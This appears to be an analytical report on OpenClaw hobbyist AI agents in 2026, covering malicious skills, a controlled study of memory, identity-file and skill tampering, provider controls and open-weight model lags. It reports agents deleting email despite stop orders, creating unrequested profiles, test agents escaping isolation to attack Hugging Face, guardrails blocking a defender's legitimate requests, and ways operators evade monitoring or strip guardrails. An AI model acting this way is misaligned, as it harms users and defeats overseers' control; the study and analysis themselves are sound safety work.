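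VirusTotal flagged 150 of the 206 skills that ClawHub finally rated malicious. SkillSpector flagged only 14 of those, but it flagged three quarters of the 25,504 that ClawHub rated suspicious. Koc and colleagues conclude that a directory needs several kinds of scanner, because malware in a file and a reckless instruction are different problems. But the suspicious label covers 38 per cent of the directory, so it gives an operator little help in choosing a skill. The foundation's staff have the opposite incentive to the security companies, since a low malware count reflects well on ClawHub.

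It is unclear how many malicious skills ClawHub still misses. Zhao and colleagues confirmed 627 in April, while ClawHub's count in May was 206. The drop could reflect removals, missed attacks or stricter definitions. By 15 July, Zhao and colleagues could still identify only 23 of their 627, which suggests that most had been removed. The removals came too late for anyone who had already installed one of these skills, because deleting a skill from the directory does not undo the theft of a password.

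### Agents that went beyond their instructions

The best-known accident involved no attacker. In February 2026, Summer Yue, who directed alignment research (which aims to make AI systems do what people intend) at Meta's superintelligence lab, described on X how her OpenClaw agent had deleted email from her inbox. She had asked it to suggest what to delete or archive, and to wait for her approval. It started deleting without approval and continued despite messages from her phone telling it to stop, until she ran to the computer hosting it.

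Yue had tried the same arrangement on a small test inbox for weeks without trouble. She thought her real inbox was too large for one session, and that her instruction to wait was lost when the framework shortened the conversation. Tests on a small inbox could not have revealed this problem, because the conversation never got long enough to be shortened. Holzbauer and colleagues cite an unwanted email deletion as anecdotal evidence of what agents can do. Yue's case is anecdotal, but she understood the risk better than almost any other operator, so it gives little reason to rely on expertise.

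Another agent, given broad instructions, did something its operator had not explicitly asked for. A computer science student told the news agency AFP that he had set up his agent to explore what it could do and to join platforms for agents. It created a profile for him on MoltMatch, a dating site where agents look for partners for their operators, and began screening matches. He did not think the profile represented him accurately.

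The student had approved the general activity but not this use of it, so it is harder than in Yue's case to say whether the action was unrequested. The harm to him seems to have been slight embarrassment. AFP also found a MoltMatch profile with photographs of a Malaysian model who had not agreed to their use. It is unclear whether an agent or a person chose the photographs, but the model had not installed anything and could not have prevented their use.

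### Moltbook's database and its human authors

The student's agent could join MoltMatch because people had begun building websites for agents. The most famous was Moltbook, a social network for OpenClaw agents. At the start of February, researchers at the security company Wiz found that anyone could read and change its database, which contained about 1.5 million access tokens for agents' accounts, some 35,000 email addresses, and private messages. A stranger with a token could have posted as someone else's agent. Moltbook secured the database within hours of hearing from Wiz, but it is unknown whether anyone malicious had found the flaw first.

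This leak came from Moltbook's code, not OpenClaw's. Moltbook's founder had let an AI system write the site, and the operators who signed their agents up had no practical way to inspect the code. Many were therefore exposed to another hobby project's mistakes as well as their own. SecurityScorecard's *What Are Moltbot and Moltbook* argues that the real risk on the site was access, not the arrival of human-level machines that some people feared.

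The database also gave reason to doubt Moltbook's size. Wiz found only about 17,000 human owners for the 1.5 million registered agents, an average of almost 90 agents each, and the site had no reliable way to check whether an account belonged to an agent. George Chalhoub, a professor at University College London, told Fortune that the agents' conversations were "mostly performative (and some of it's faked)". Tenable, another security company, joined the site undercover and found no easy way to tell agents from spam programs or people pretending to be agents.

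The Tsinghua University estimate that Shambaugh used put the human share of activity on Moltbook at just over half. It could be quite inaccurate, because it depends on how well researchers can recognise a human from the pattern of posts, but it is enough to make Moltbook poor evidence of what agents do when nobody directs them. Tenable's researcher also tried to get agents on the site to reveal information about their computers and to run a command. The experiment had "minimal success", though some accounts did reveal information.

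### A controlled test with a real installation

Anecdotes cannot show how often an agent would fail in the same situation. Wang, Tu and colleagues tested this on a working copy of OpenClaw running on a Mac mini with live connections to Gmail, the payment service Stripe and the computer's files. They used their own accounts and kept Stripe in test mode, so no money moved and no outsider received an email.

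The researchers designed 12 harmful outcomes. Half were leaks, such as sending out access keys, customer records, a passport scan or psychiatric notes. The others were hard-to-reverse actions, including refunding every recent payment, permanently deleting email, and sending a false notice to end a contract. The agent failed a test if it took the harmful action without asking for confirmation, and passed if it refused, asked a question or merely stalled.

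Each outcome had a baseline version, in which the agent received the request with nothing planted beforehand. In the other versions, the researchers first planted false facts in the agent's memory, altered the files that describe its personality and owner, or installed a malicious skill, all of which persist between sessions. In most of these tests, they then opened a new session and made a request that relied on the planted material. For example, a false note about the owner's habits could make a mass refund look routine. The researchers tested each model on 12 baseline cases and 76 cases with tampering, and averaged the results over five runs.

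| What the researchers planted | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.4 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 10.0% | 25.0% | 36.7% | 26.7% | 24.6% |
| A false memory | 44.2% | 80.8% | 83.3% | 89.2% | 74.4% |
| Altered identity files | 33.1% | 63.1% | 75.4% | 85.4% | 64.3% |
| A malicious skill | 55.4% | 57.7% | 71.5% | 88.5% | 68.3% |

Wang, Tu and colleagues conclude that the weakness lies in the agent's design rather than in any particular model. Their detailed results support this for skills that hide a harmful program. Models usually run such programs without reading them, and even Opus 4.6 failed every one of these tests. But the choice of model mattered a great deal when the attack was in the skill's written instructions, where Opus 4.6 failed only 3.3 per cent of the time, compared with 75 per cent for Sonnet 4.5.

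The researchers also tried four defences, testing three of them only on Sonnet 4.5. The best of those three was a security skill that gave the agent a checklist to go through before acting. It cut the failure rate to 17.5 per cent for false memories and 9.2 per cent for altered identity files, but malicious skills still succeeded 63.8 per cent of the time. The security skill had to be loaded at the start of each session because the agent rarely consulted it otherwise. Adding general safety rules or facts to the agent's files helped less.

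The fourth defence told the agent to wait for its owner's approval before changing its memory or identity files. Across the four models, the share of malicious changes that got through fell from 87 to 5 per cent. The share of legitimate changes that got through, such as recording a contact's details, also fell, from 100 to about 6 per cent. Wang, Tu and colleagues present this as a trade-off between safety and an agent's ability to learn. The trade-off may be milder in practice because owners can approve legitimate changes, but those who approve nearly everything may not notice the malicious ones.

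The failure rates measure how often attacks succeed once an attacker has access to the agent, not how often they succeed in everyday use. The researchers wrote their own attacks and sent their prompts over Telegram, a channel an owner would normally use. In the skill tests, the operator had already installed the malicious skill. The researchers did not test how hard it is to gain such access. The study covered only one framework and 12 outcomes, and all four models now have successors. Wang, Tu and colleagues think their results are probably a lower bound because attackers could combine methods, but this applies only to attackers who already have access.

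With nothing planted, the agents still took the harmful action in about a quarter of the trials. Opus 4.6 did so in 6 of 60 trials (10 per cent). These baseline failures may be the most relevant to ordinary operators, because an owner who phrases a request carelessly could get a similar result without any attacker.

### Who bore the harm

Most of the recorded harm fell on operators. Malicious skills were built to rob the people who installed them, Yue lost her own email, and the student got a dating profile he had not asked for. Moltbook's leak mainly exposed people who had registered agents. The clearest victims who had not chosen to run an agent are Scott Shambaugh, whom the MJ Rathbun agent attacked, and the model on MoltMatch, if an agent was involved in her case.

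Nobody can turn this into a reliable percentage, because no source gives the amount of money stolen through skills or the number of exposed agents that attackers took over. *Then there is prompt injection, a malicious email* (2026) comes closest to a survey of operators' own reports. It draws on 162 posts about security, selected from more than 25,000 Reddit posts about OpenClaw, and 180 GitHub issues. These are mostly useful for finding weaknesses, because a post about a security worry may not describe a loss.

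The record also probably understates the harm to other people. Yue could see her agent deleting email, but someone who receives a fraudulent message from a friend's hijacked agent sees only the friend's name. A customer whose details leak through a shopkeeper's assistant may never find out how. Operators' losses go unreported too, because a stolen password doesn't show which skill took it. But operators at least know they have an agent to suspect. Shambaugh knew that an agent had attacked him only because the account's website identified it as one.

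## What model companies can still withhold

A company worried about autonomous agents can withhold the agent or the model. It can decide not to sell an agent, or sell one that stays in a sandbox and asks before it sends anything, but a free framework almost immediately supplies the loop, tools and broad permissions that the company left out. The company can also train its model to refuse certain requests, restrict who may use it, or keep it unreleased. No framework can make up for these limits, because frameworks such as OpenClaw only carry out actions that a model proposes, so an operator whose model refuses to write a blackmail letter needs another model.

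If a company had shelved an always-on assistant in 2025 because nobody had solved prompt injection, its customers could still have had one two months after OpenClaw's release by connecting the company's model to free software. The company would have protected only the customers who never install such software. It has some control over the others because they need an account to use its model, but the better their alternatives are, the less control it has.

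### Training the model to refuse or to ask

A model's training works in every framework, and it protects people who have never read a security warning. When Wang, Tu and colleagues tested Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro in the same framework with the same requests, Claude took the harmful action far less often. OpenClaw leaves its approval prompt off by default, but a model that asks for approval before it refunds every customer gives its operator the same check.

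The question helps only if somebody reads it, and an operator can tell the agent to stop asking, as MJ Rathbun's operator did. An operator who meets a refusal can switch to a model that refuses less. Anyone can also strip the guardrails from an open-weight model, as Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026) points out. One way is to train the model a little further on examples in which it complies. This takes some skill, but one person who has it can publish the altered copy for everyone else. The model's maker can't cut those users off, because they don't need an account with it to run the copy.

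Most operators have no reason to go to that trouble. Someone who wants a tidier inbox also wants the agent to check before deleting everything in it. So training is most effective against accidents, which probably account for most of the danger from hobbyists, and least effective against people who intend harm.

Safeguards can also turn away people with good intentions, because a defender's questions about an attack can look much like an attacker's. Hugging Face, a company that hosts open-weight models, came under attack in July 2026 and asked closed frontier models for help. The models' guardrails blocked the requests, according to an analysis by the research firm RedMonk, summarised in @IT's *企業が使うAIモデル、1年半で6割超が「中国製」に*. Hugging Face then turned to GLM, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai.

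### Watching accounts and closing them

A provider can search all its customers' prompts for misuse, which no framework author can do. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* includes guidelines for agents. A revised version, which took effect on 12 November 2026, covers both programmers who pay for direct access to the model and people who use Claude inside someone else's product, according to the law firm Marks & Clerk in *Be Nice To Claude* (2026). Anthropic can warn offenders, slow or limit their access, suspend them or end their service, according to *Anthropic запретила перепродажу и проксирование доступа к Claude* (2026).

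In the same revision, Anthropic banned reselling subscriptions through intermediaries and giving false descriptions of the end users. These rules matter for monitoring. If a reseller puts a hundred users behind one account, Anthropic sees their requests as one customer's and cannot suspend one user without cutting off the rest.

In February 2026, Google suspended accounts on a larger scale, cutting off numerous OpenClaw users from Antigravity, its AI development platform, according to Digital Watch's *OpenClaw users face account suspensions under Google AI rules*. They had logged in through an OpenClaw plug-in to get Google's Gemini models at a subsidised price, and the traffic had degraded the service. Some complained that Google had given no warning. Tech Digest's *Google restricts Gemini users over terms violations linked to third party tools* reports that Steinberger called the restrictions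 "draconian" but said he would remove support for Antigravity from OpenClaw. Google had no authority over OpenClaw's code, but it got Steinberger to agree to change it by suspending users' accounts.

A suspended operator loses access to a model but keeps the agent, with its memory, skills and stored passwords. The operator can usually restart it by opening an account with another provider and changing a setting. An operator who expects trouble can avoid monitoring from the start by spreading requests over several providers, as Rathbun's operator did, or by choosing a host that promises to store nothing, which would keep the agent's traffic private. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, mentions that people who test models use such hosts to keep their questions private.

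### Prices and terms of access

An agent that works day and night uses a model far more than a person typing questions does. Early in 2026 many OpenClaw operators paid for Claude through a flat-rate subscription, so Anthropic bore the cost of every extra hour. 凤凰网's *Anthropic刚说免费送Agent额度，结果2小时后就反悔了* (2026) recounts the company's response. Anthropic first changed a setting on its servers that suddenly stopped OpenClaw and several coding tools from working with subscriptions. In mid-February it wrote the restriction into its terms, and on 4 April it barred subscribers from using their plans with any outside framework.

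Anthropic attributed the April decision to demand on its systems, not to safety. Such tools "put an outsized strain on our systems", it wrote in an email quoted in TechRadar's *Bad news Claude users*. Operators could continue if they paid for their usage. The Next Web's *Anthropic cuts Claude subscribers off from OpenClaw in cost crackdown* (2026) estimated that costs would rise up to fiftyfold for thousands of people. One heavy user, writing in Forrester's *OpenClaw Is Dead*, put the metered cost at $25 to $50 a day, or $750 to $1,500 over 30 days, and found it unacceptable.

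In June, Anthropic announced that agents would get a separate monthly credit, but suspended the plan two hours later. By November, *Legal and compliance*, a page of Anthropic's documentation, required outside developers to use paid access keys and barred them from routing their users' requests through subscription logins. Anthropic reserved the right to enforce this without notice. It still allowed subscribers to sign in to an unmodified copy of Claude Code, its own coding agent, even if another company hosted it.

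These episodes show that a provider can, within a day, change what it costs to run thousands of agents it didn't build. A provider could also raise prices to slow hobbyists down for safety reasons. But a high price only discourages operators from using that provider's model, and they can keep their agents running if a cheaper model is good enough.

### Which models operators use

OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to hundreds of models, publishes usage figures for the programs that use it. In November 2026, its page for OpenClaw showed that the ten models with the most traffic that month had processed about 11.9 trillion tokens. None came from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, and the only American model was NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 Ultra. Step 5 Preview, from the Chinese company StepFun, accounted for 6.7 trillion of the tokens. Four versions of DeepSeek's V4 models followed with a combined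 2.6 trillion.

Step 5 Preview processed 57 per cent of the ten models' tokens, and the makers of the other nine usually publish their models' weights. If Step 5 Preview is also open-weight, practically all of this traffic ran on models that anyone may download. If it is not, a single company could withdraw the model that handled more than half of the traffic.

OpenRouter's customers are not typical of all operators, though. The service appeals to people who compare prices, and its data leave out anyone who connects OpenClaw to a ChatGPT subscription, buys a key directly from Anthropic, or runs a model at home. Token counts also don't show how many people use a model. One agent that checks a mailbox every few minutes can use more tokens than hundreds that run once a day, and an operator may give a cheap model the routine work and an expensive one the harder jobs.

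The rest of OpenRouter's traffic has moved the same way. Infobae's *Los modelos de IA abiertos quedan a tres puntos de los cerrados* (2026), on a report by Mozilla, the non-profit behind the Firefox browser, notes that August 2026 was the first month in which an open-weight model received the most requests, after 51 weeks with a Google model in the lead. But in Mozilla's survey of programmers building products, 79 per cent used open models and 51 per cent had put one into a finished product, compared with 63 per cent for closed models. Mozilla promotes open models, so the finding that closed models lead in finished products is the more believable one.

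Anthropic's prices probably sent some operators to cheaper models, but the November figures cannot show how many because they include no month from before the change. Any who moved also lost whatever protection Claude's training had given them. Wang, Tu and colleagues tested four models, all of them closed, so their results don't show how often an agent running on Step 5 or DeepSeek would make a mass refund without asking. The Next Web headlined an article *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. If that is right, a provider that prices hobbyists out may make their agents more dangerous.

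The operators who moved are still subject to some control. An open-weight model on OpenRouter runs on a hosting company's machines, and that company can watch traffic and close accounts much as Anthropic can. But many companies can host the same model, so an operator rejected by one can try another.

### How many months withholding buys

Keeping a capability unreleased is the strongest measure a company has, because operators then cannot get it with any account or at any price. They can only wait until somebody publishes a model that is as good. One company can therefore keep a capability from hobbyists for, at most, roughly as long as open-weight models lag behind closed ones.

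Several groups have measured the gap between open-weight and closed models. The research institute Epoch AI uses an index that combines many tests to measure how far the best open-weight model trails the best closed one. The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) focused on hacking and found that GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, performed about as well as a closed model from February 2026 on short cyber tasks and one from November 2025 on longer simulated attacks. In October, Epoch AI's Jaeho Lee and Alexander Barry compared GLM-5.2's successor with closed models on a separate cyber index in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*. Mozilla used data on the length of tasks that models can complete, as Tom's Hardware described in *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*.

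The newest estimate is from December. For each open-weight model, Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, found the first day the public could use a closed model that scored at least as high.

| Date (2026) | What the estimate covers | Lag | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| May | General capability, average since January | 4 months | Epoch AI |
| July | Cyber tasks | 4 to 7 months | AISI |
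| September | Length of tasks completed | 4.4 months | Tom's Hardware |
| October | Cyber index | 6 to 7 months | Lee and Barry |
| 3 December | General capability, best open-weight model | 93 days | Raschka |
| 3 December | General capability, best American open-weight model | 177 days | Raschka |

The lag depends on when it is measured. When Moonshot AI published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November, the model was 64 days behind. By 3 December nobody had published the weights of a better model, so the lag had grown to 93 days. An estimate made on the day of a big release therefore understates the wait an operator typically faces.

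AISI had earlier measured a lag of 6 to 10 months on cyber tasks, so by its own measurements the gap has narrowed. Lee and Barry's longer figure does not prove that it has widened again, because they used different tests. CAISI, the American government's counterpart to AISI, judged GLM-5.2 to be probably the best open-weight model for cyber work when it was released, but still significantly weaker than the strongest closed American models.

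If the trends in Mozilla's data continued, open models would catch up with closed ones in about 11 months, but a new closed model can undo months of that progress in a day. Mozilla notes on its chart that "the gap resets every release cycle". It estimates that the length of task that models can handle doubles every 3.9 months for open models and every 5.5 months for closed ones. Open models lag by 4.4 months, or 0.8 of a doubling for closed models, and they gain about 0.075 of a doubling each month.

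The published lags may be too short for another reason. *How far behind are open models* compares results on public tests, which model makers can prepare for, with results on private ones. It concludes that public tests understate the gap by almost a factor of two, so a four-month lag would become nearly eight. Part of that difference may come from hosting companies that run open-weight models badly. The finding still mostly applies to hobbyists, because many of them rent from those same companies.

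For an operator who rents an open-weight model, three to eight months is a reasonable range for late 2026, with cyber skills towards the upper end. The eight-month ceiling assumes that withholding a model does not slow the companies that copy it, but it might. In a September advisory that Tom's Hardware describes, American security agencies relayed an allegation that Moonshot had trained Kimi K3 on the outputs of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. Mozilla called the claim "asserted, and unshown". If open-weight developers do learn from closed models this way, they cannot start copying a model until people outside its company can use it, so an unreleased capability would stay out of reach for longer than the table suggests.

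Each time companies withhold a new model, hobbyists have to work with capabilities a few months old, and everybody else has that time to fix what the new model can break. AISI warned that defenders have less time as this lag shrinks, according to The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago*. Clem Delangue, who runs Hugging Face, argues that open models help defenders more than attackers, since a system that stops one attack can then stop millions. Papadatos, a critic also quoted by The Next Web, replies that a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week and a hospital cannot. A delay of a few months is much more useful to software companies that can patch quickly than to organisations that would not use the time.

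### Why hardware lengthens the delay

All these estimates compare a closed model with the best open-weight model running on suitable machines, which few individuals own. A computer must hold a model's parameters in fast memory, because any of them may matter for the next token. Kimi K3's parameters take up about 1.56 terabytes even in a compressed format, according to Tom's Hardware. A home computer with a generous 64 gigabytes of memory would hold about 4 per cent of them. The developers of vLLM, a popular program for running large models, call for at least eight of NVIDIA's GB300 data-centre chips to run the model.

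An operator who wants to depend on nobody has to wait for a much smaller model to become as good. In Mozilla's figures, the best open-weight model was three points behind the closed leader on one index, the best that fits on a single server was about 10 points behind, and the best that fits on a single graphics processor about 23. Points do not convert neatly into time, but if three points correspond to a lag of around four months, 10 points probably mean well over half a year and 23 points more than a year. Even the single processor may cost more than a car. Inkling-Small, from the American company Thinking Machines, is unusual among capable open models in fitting on one chip, but it needs at least 180 gigabytes of memory.

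Weak hardware limits agents more than it limits chatbots. An agent sends the model a long prompt at every step of a job, so the delay on a slow machine repeats dozens of times. A weaker model's extra mistakes also compound over a long job, as AutoGPT's did.

Operators can avoid the longer wait by renting a large open-weight model from a hosting company, and OpenRouter's figures suggest that many do. This gives them recent capabilities at a low price, but the hosting company can watch them and cut them off. Operators who are free of such control mostly have the weakest models.

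Hobbyists also rely on a handful of companies to keep publishing weights, and those companies can withhold them too. A RedMonk analysis summarised by @IT found that companies now wait longer between announcing a model and releasing its weights, and that their reasons have shifted from safety checks to business. Meta released the weights of Llama 2 on the day it announced the model, took 96 days with Llama 3.1, and keeps its newer Muse Spark closed. Alibaba lets anyone use a small version of Qwen 3.8-Max freely but restricts commercial use of the full one. If more companies follow them, the lag could grow again, though nobody can take back the models already released.

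### Reaching self-run agents through other companies

If operators of large open-weight models still need somebody else's data centre, its owner might do some of what a model provider does. *Visibility into AI Agents* (Chan, Ezell et al., 2024) makes a proposal along these lines. It considers three measures to help governments and the public know where agents are at work, for what purpose and on whose behalf. An identifier would tell the people and programs an agent deals with that it is an agent, and possibly who is responsible for it. Real-time monitoring would catch dangerous behaviour as it happens, and activity logs would let investigators reconstruct it later.

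A company that runs agents for its customers can introduce identifiers, monitoring and logs itself. For agents that people run on their own, Chan and colleagues suggested relying on the companies those agents depend on. A firm that rents out computing power could make any of these measures a condition of service. A firm that offers agents a tool or an online service could turn away those without an identifier.

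In the dental appointment example, the company hosting the model would see the email and the agent's reply, and Google would see activity in the operator's mailbox and calendar. Either could keep a log. But the agent uses the operator's own login, so Google may have no sign that a program moved the appointment rather than a person. An operator who wants to hide an agent can also just leave out the identifier. For example, OpenRouter can count OpenClaw's traffic because the software includes its name in its requests, but the code is free and anyone can edit that line.

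Monitoring computing power is more useful for finding the most capable models than for finding most agents. OpenClaw's gateway runs on a small home computer, and the operator may rent the model from a host in another country. A small model run at home uses no data centre. A rule aimed at large customers would also miss hobbyists, because a single agent uses very little of a data centre's capacity and its requests look much like those of other users.

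The measures would have drawbacks for everyone they did reach. A host that monitors an email agent reads emails from people who never agreed to be monitored, and the logs become a target for thieves. Chan and colleagues themselves discuss the risk to privacy and the power that companies would gain from collecting this information. Many operators chose OpenClaw to keep their data away from large companies, and strict monitoring by hosts would give them a reason to switch to a small model run at home, where no one else could observe the agent.

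Partial coverage may still help. Most operators do what is convenient, and honest ones gain little by deleting an identifier. A host that noticed the same malicious email reaching thousands of agents could block it for all of them, including those run by careless operators, who account for most of the risk. The measures would be much less effective against an operator like MJ Rathbun's, who had already gone to some trouble to stay unknown.

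### The companies' own agents

A hobbyist's alternatives matter only when a hobbyist would cause the harm. The attack on Hugging Face came from agents that OpenAI was testing in July 2026 to see how well they could hack. They broke out of the test and into Hugging Face's systems. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, investigated and reported in August that about 700 of roughly 1,200 agents had joined the attack, although they were supposed to be isolated from one another.

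No known incident with a hobbyist's agent comes close to this. Summer Yue lost email, and Scott Shambaugh had to deal with an insulting blog post. The comparison is not quite fair, since specialists examined OpenAI's agents in detail and nobody examines hobbyists' agents that way. But there are good reasons to expect the worst accidents inside companies. A company's staff use its most capable models months before the public does, and longer still before an open-weight model catches up. They can also run many copies at once. Running 1,200 agents would cost $30,000 a day at $25 each, the low end of what Forrester's heavy user paid per day, and few hobbyists would spend that on an experiment.

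OpenAI chose the model, the task, the number of agents and the barriers around them. It could have run the test differently without anyone else's cooperation, and if it had, no free framework could have produced the same accident. As in the worked example, preventing such a harm reduces total harm no matter how many people run OpenClaw.

Withholding a model from the public does not remove this danger, because the company still runs the model on its own computers. If a company keeps a capability from hobbyists for six months, its own agents are the ones most likely to misuse it during that time.

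## How hobby projects affect company products and safety work

A company considering selling an always-on agent doesn't know how many people want one or how much access they would give it. OpenClaw's operators supplied much of that information in early 2026, at no risk to the companies. Steinberger paid for the project himself and was losing up to $10,000 a month on the server, according to Fortune. Operators connected their mailboxes despite blunt warnings, and strangers found many of the design faults.

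This can weaken company restraint even if no executive cares less about safety than before. A company gives up more by waiting once it knows that the customers exist. Its product is also compared with a new rival. An agent that reads all of someone's email might look reckless next to a chatbot, but it can seem careful next to a free program that also runs commands without asking. The Information reported that NVIDIA, Perplexity and a start-up called Genspark were all offering versions of OpenClaw, and that Genspark presented its own as safer than the original. Genspark gave each customer a separate computer in the cloud, so that bad code would in theory damage only that machine. As with a container, the customer's online accounts were still exposed.

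### OpenAI hires OpenClaw's author

Mark Zuckerberg of Meta was the first to court Steinberger, followed by Sam Altman of OpenAI, and Satya Nadella of Microsoft also got in touch, according to trend. Steinberger wrote in February that he could see OpenClaw becoming a huge company but did not want to run another one. He had shown that one person could write the software, but he wanted to build an agent that "even my mum can use". He thought this would take access to the newest models and much more thought about safety, so he went to a model company.

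Altman promised that OpenClaw would "live in a foundation" with OpenAI's continued support, as Mijares Torres (2026) reported in *OpenAI hires OpenClaw AI agent developer Peter Steinberg*. He also expected Steinberger's work on personal agents to quickly become a core part of OpenAI's products, according to The Decoder's *OpenClaw developer Peter Steinberger joins OpenAI to build AI agents*. OpenAI hired Steinberger without taking over OpenClaw's code or the blame for its faults. The company now has its own persistent agent, Dots, and Steinberger told trend that his Dots agent had pointed out a clash in his calendar that morning.

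The hire gave OpenAI some influence over software it does not own. Steinberger still makes OpenClaw's technical decisions, and he also leads Claw Labs, a team inside OpenAI that works on "shared product improvements", according to OpenClaw. The foundation wants to be "the Switzerland of AI", neutral among models and companies, and OpenAI has promised to keep the project independent. But OpenAI's managers could ask Steinberger to make OpenClaw request approval before it sends an email, or to loosen its permissions. The licence limits this influence, since anyone who dislikes a change can publish a copy without it.

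### Microsoft's path from "virus" to Scout

Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, at first refused to launch OpenClaw because of security concerns. In March, he told a Morgan Stanley audience that the software was "a fantastic innovation", but that launching it would be "considered Microsoft launching a virus". Constellation Research's *Microsoft CEO Nadella* quotes the remark at length, and Reworked identifies the event.

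Agents built by Microsoft employees led to a product. Omar Shahine, a long-time employee, used OpenClaw in his spare time to build Lobster, an assistant with its own email address that handled travel plans and family reminders. GeekWire reports that he showed it to a group of colleagues on 26 February and by 31 March had a new job bringing OpenClaw to Microsoft 365, the company's office software. Another employee, Jakob Werner, had been building a desktop agent called ClawPilot. By 1 May, more than 3,000 employees were using ClawPilot every day, up from 100 the previous week.

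Microsoft (2026) announced the result, an agent called Scout, on 2 June. Nadella brought Steinberger on stage at the company's Build conference, according to Fortune's *Microsoft moves to remain AI's center of gravity* (2026). In *Microsoft embraces OpenClaw*, Heath (2026) counted 28 mentions of OpenClaw in the keynote and five of OpenAI, Microsoft's long-standing partner.

Scout differs a good deal from the program Nadella had refused to launch, so his reversal was smaller than it appears from these dates. Each Scout agent has its own identity in the customer's staff directory, so a company can tell which actions came from an agent. According to Microsoft, the agent runs in a container that the surrounding system treats as untrusted, and login tokens and rules stay outside it. Only customers in a preview programme could install the first release. In May, Microsoft's Defender security team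 was still advising against running OpenClaw itself on a standard home or work computer.

It is less clear how often Scout needs a user's approval. Runtime's *How Microsoft took on the OpenClaw fad* reports that users must approve every action that changes something. Microsoft's announcement says only that sensitive actions "can require" a person's approval, which would leave customers free to drop the requirement.

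NVIDIA promoted OpenClaw without such hesitation. At its March conference, its chief executive Jensen Huang called OpenClaw "as big of a deal as Linux", the free operating system that runs much of the internet, and said every company needed an OpenClaw strategy, according to *Clawfather on joining OpenAI* (Heath, 2026). NVIDIA sells the chips that models run on, and agents that work all night need more of them. Rene Haas, who runs the chip designer Arm, made this connection explicitly, citing OpenClaw as a reason to expect a huge increase in tokens per user. According to OpenClaw, the Chinese company Tencent assigned full-time maintainers to the project's security, stability and skill directory, and set up a direct line for its own security staff to share the flaws they find.

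### Whether the companies would have released agents anyway

Companies were selling agents before OpenClaw became known, and Microsoft had more on the way. GeekWire describes Copilot Tasks, a consumer agent for chores such as sorting email and booking travel, and Copilot Cowork, which uses Anthropic's technology to act inside Office programs. Shahine complained that neither worked around the clock with access to the user's whole life. Neither could, for example, move a call that clashed with a family dinner. Microsoft would very likely have sold agents without OpenClaw, but the hobby project seems to have changed the kind of agent, from one that does a job on request to one that is always on and has access to far more.

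Google's motives are less clear. Its Gemini Spark was already available to some American subscribers when Microsoft announced Scout, and Thurrott's *Build 2026* (2026) found the two very similar. *Microsoft Announces AI Autopilot*, a news report on the Scout launch, suggested that Spark could be a response to OpenClaw. The order of events is weak evidence for that, because Google runs many people's email and calendars and had good reasons to build such an agent whatever Steinberger did.

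The evidence of influence is more direct for Meta, though it is second-hand. In the trend interview, Steinberger's interviewer said that Meta's head of product had credited OpenClaw with substantially influencing his thinking about Muse, the company's personal agent. A competitor has little reason to invent such a claim. Steinberger replied that the idea mattered most and that people could understand it without reading the code. He thought the idea might have spread less widely or more slowly if he had kept the code closed.

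His answer fits the history of the software. AutoGPT's design had been public since 2023, and Steinberger's first version took him an hour, so any of these companies could have built one earlier. They lacked evidence that people would trust such a program with their accounts. OpenClaw most likely brought always-on agents forward by months rather than years, because models were improving quickly and somebody else would soon have tried the same thing. That is a guess, since nobody can observe what would have happened without OpenClaw. If it is right, the damage to company restraint was temporary, and it has to be weighed against whatever people learned from seeing agents fail early.

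### The case for weak agents now

Zvi Mowshowitz argued in *On AutoGPT* (April 2023) that early tinkering was good. By his own account, AutoGPT had accomplished almost nothing at that point.

Mowshowitz's first choice was for AI systems not to be agents at all. People could question a very capable model that pursued no goals, and perhaps use its answers to work out how to build safer agents later. But this plan fails as soon as anybody runs the model in a loop to make it an agent, and ChaosGPT had just shown that somebody would. Since people were going to build agents anyway, he preferred that they do it while models were weak. Otherwise models would keep improving without being used as agents, and the first good framework would suddenly turn a very capable model into a very capable agent. He called this danger an "agent overhang".

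The jump could be very sudden, because errors compound over a long job. Raising an agent's reliability at each step from 95 to 99.9 per cent would raise its success rate on 50-step jobs from about 8 to about 95 per cent. People who had used agents all along would see them improve gradually and have time to notice what goes wrong, but anyone who built their first agent at 99.9 per cent would go from no agents to nearly reliable ones without having learned how they misbehave.

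Mowshowitz hoped that weak agents would set off "fire alarms", accidents small enough to survive but alarming enough to make people act. Even if agents were inevitable, as he assumed, this would work only if people responded to the alarms and the tinkering didn't speed up dangerous agents more than it sped up precautions. He said he was highly uncertain how far and how fast the technology would go.

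### The alarm of 2023

In *Agentized LLMs will change the alignment landscape*, Seth Herd (2023) was frightened by how little work the same programs had taken. BabyAGI had taken about three days, and he thought improvements might come just as easily. He expected an internet full of agents within a year, and called the effect on the urgency of AI safety "absolutely bone-chilling". He also thought attack was easier than defence, and concluded that if anybody could run an agent, the world would eventually need very strong monitoring, up to and including breaking all encryption. If he is right, the case for early tinkering is much weaker.

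AutoGPT's developers described continuous mode as "potentially dangerous" in the instructions and did not recommend it, but they included the command to turn it on.

But Herd was also hopeful, because these agents took their goals in English and reasoned in English, so people could read what an agent was trying to do. He thought this might make parts of the safety problem much easier than researchers had feared. OpenClaw's SOUL.md is the kind of readable instruction he had in mind, although MJ Rathbun's file did not establish why the agent attacked Scott Shambaugh.

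One reader's comment under Herd's post is important to Mowshowitz's argument. The reader thought an early disaster might be survivable because agents like AutoGPT depended on OpenAI's model, and OpenAI could stop them by closing the account. An agent running on an open-weight model could not be stopped this way. On this view, accidents are most useful while hobbyists still depend on models hosted by companies, and become less useful as downloadable models improve. Another reader disliked the jokes about ChaosGPT because people were learning to tell an AI to hurt them and laugh when it failed, and that habit would be harmful once an AI could succeed.

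### How the two predictions fared

Herd got the timing wrong, since a year after his post most people who had tried AutoGPT had long since given it up. He was closer on the direction, because by 2026 a hobbyist could run an agent that did real work and real damage. One sceptic in the same discussion had argued that AutoGPT's failures counted against the whole approach, because a sufficiently capable model would succeed even in a crude framework. The sceptic was roughly right about capable models but wrong to dismiss the approach, which worked once models improved, even though the frameworks were still crude.

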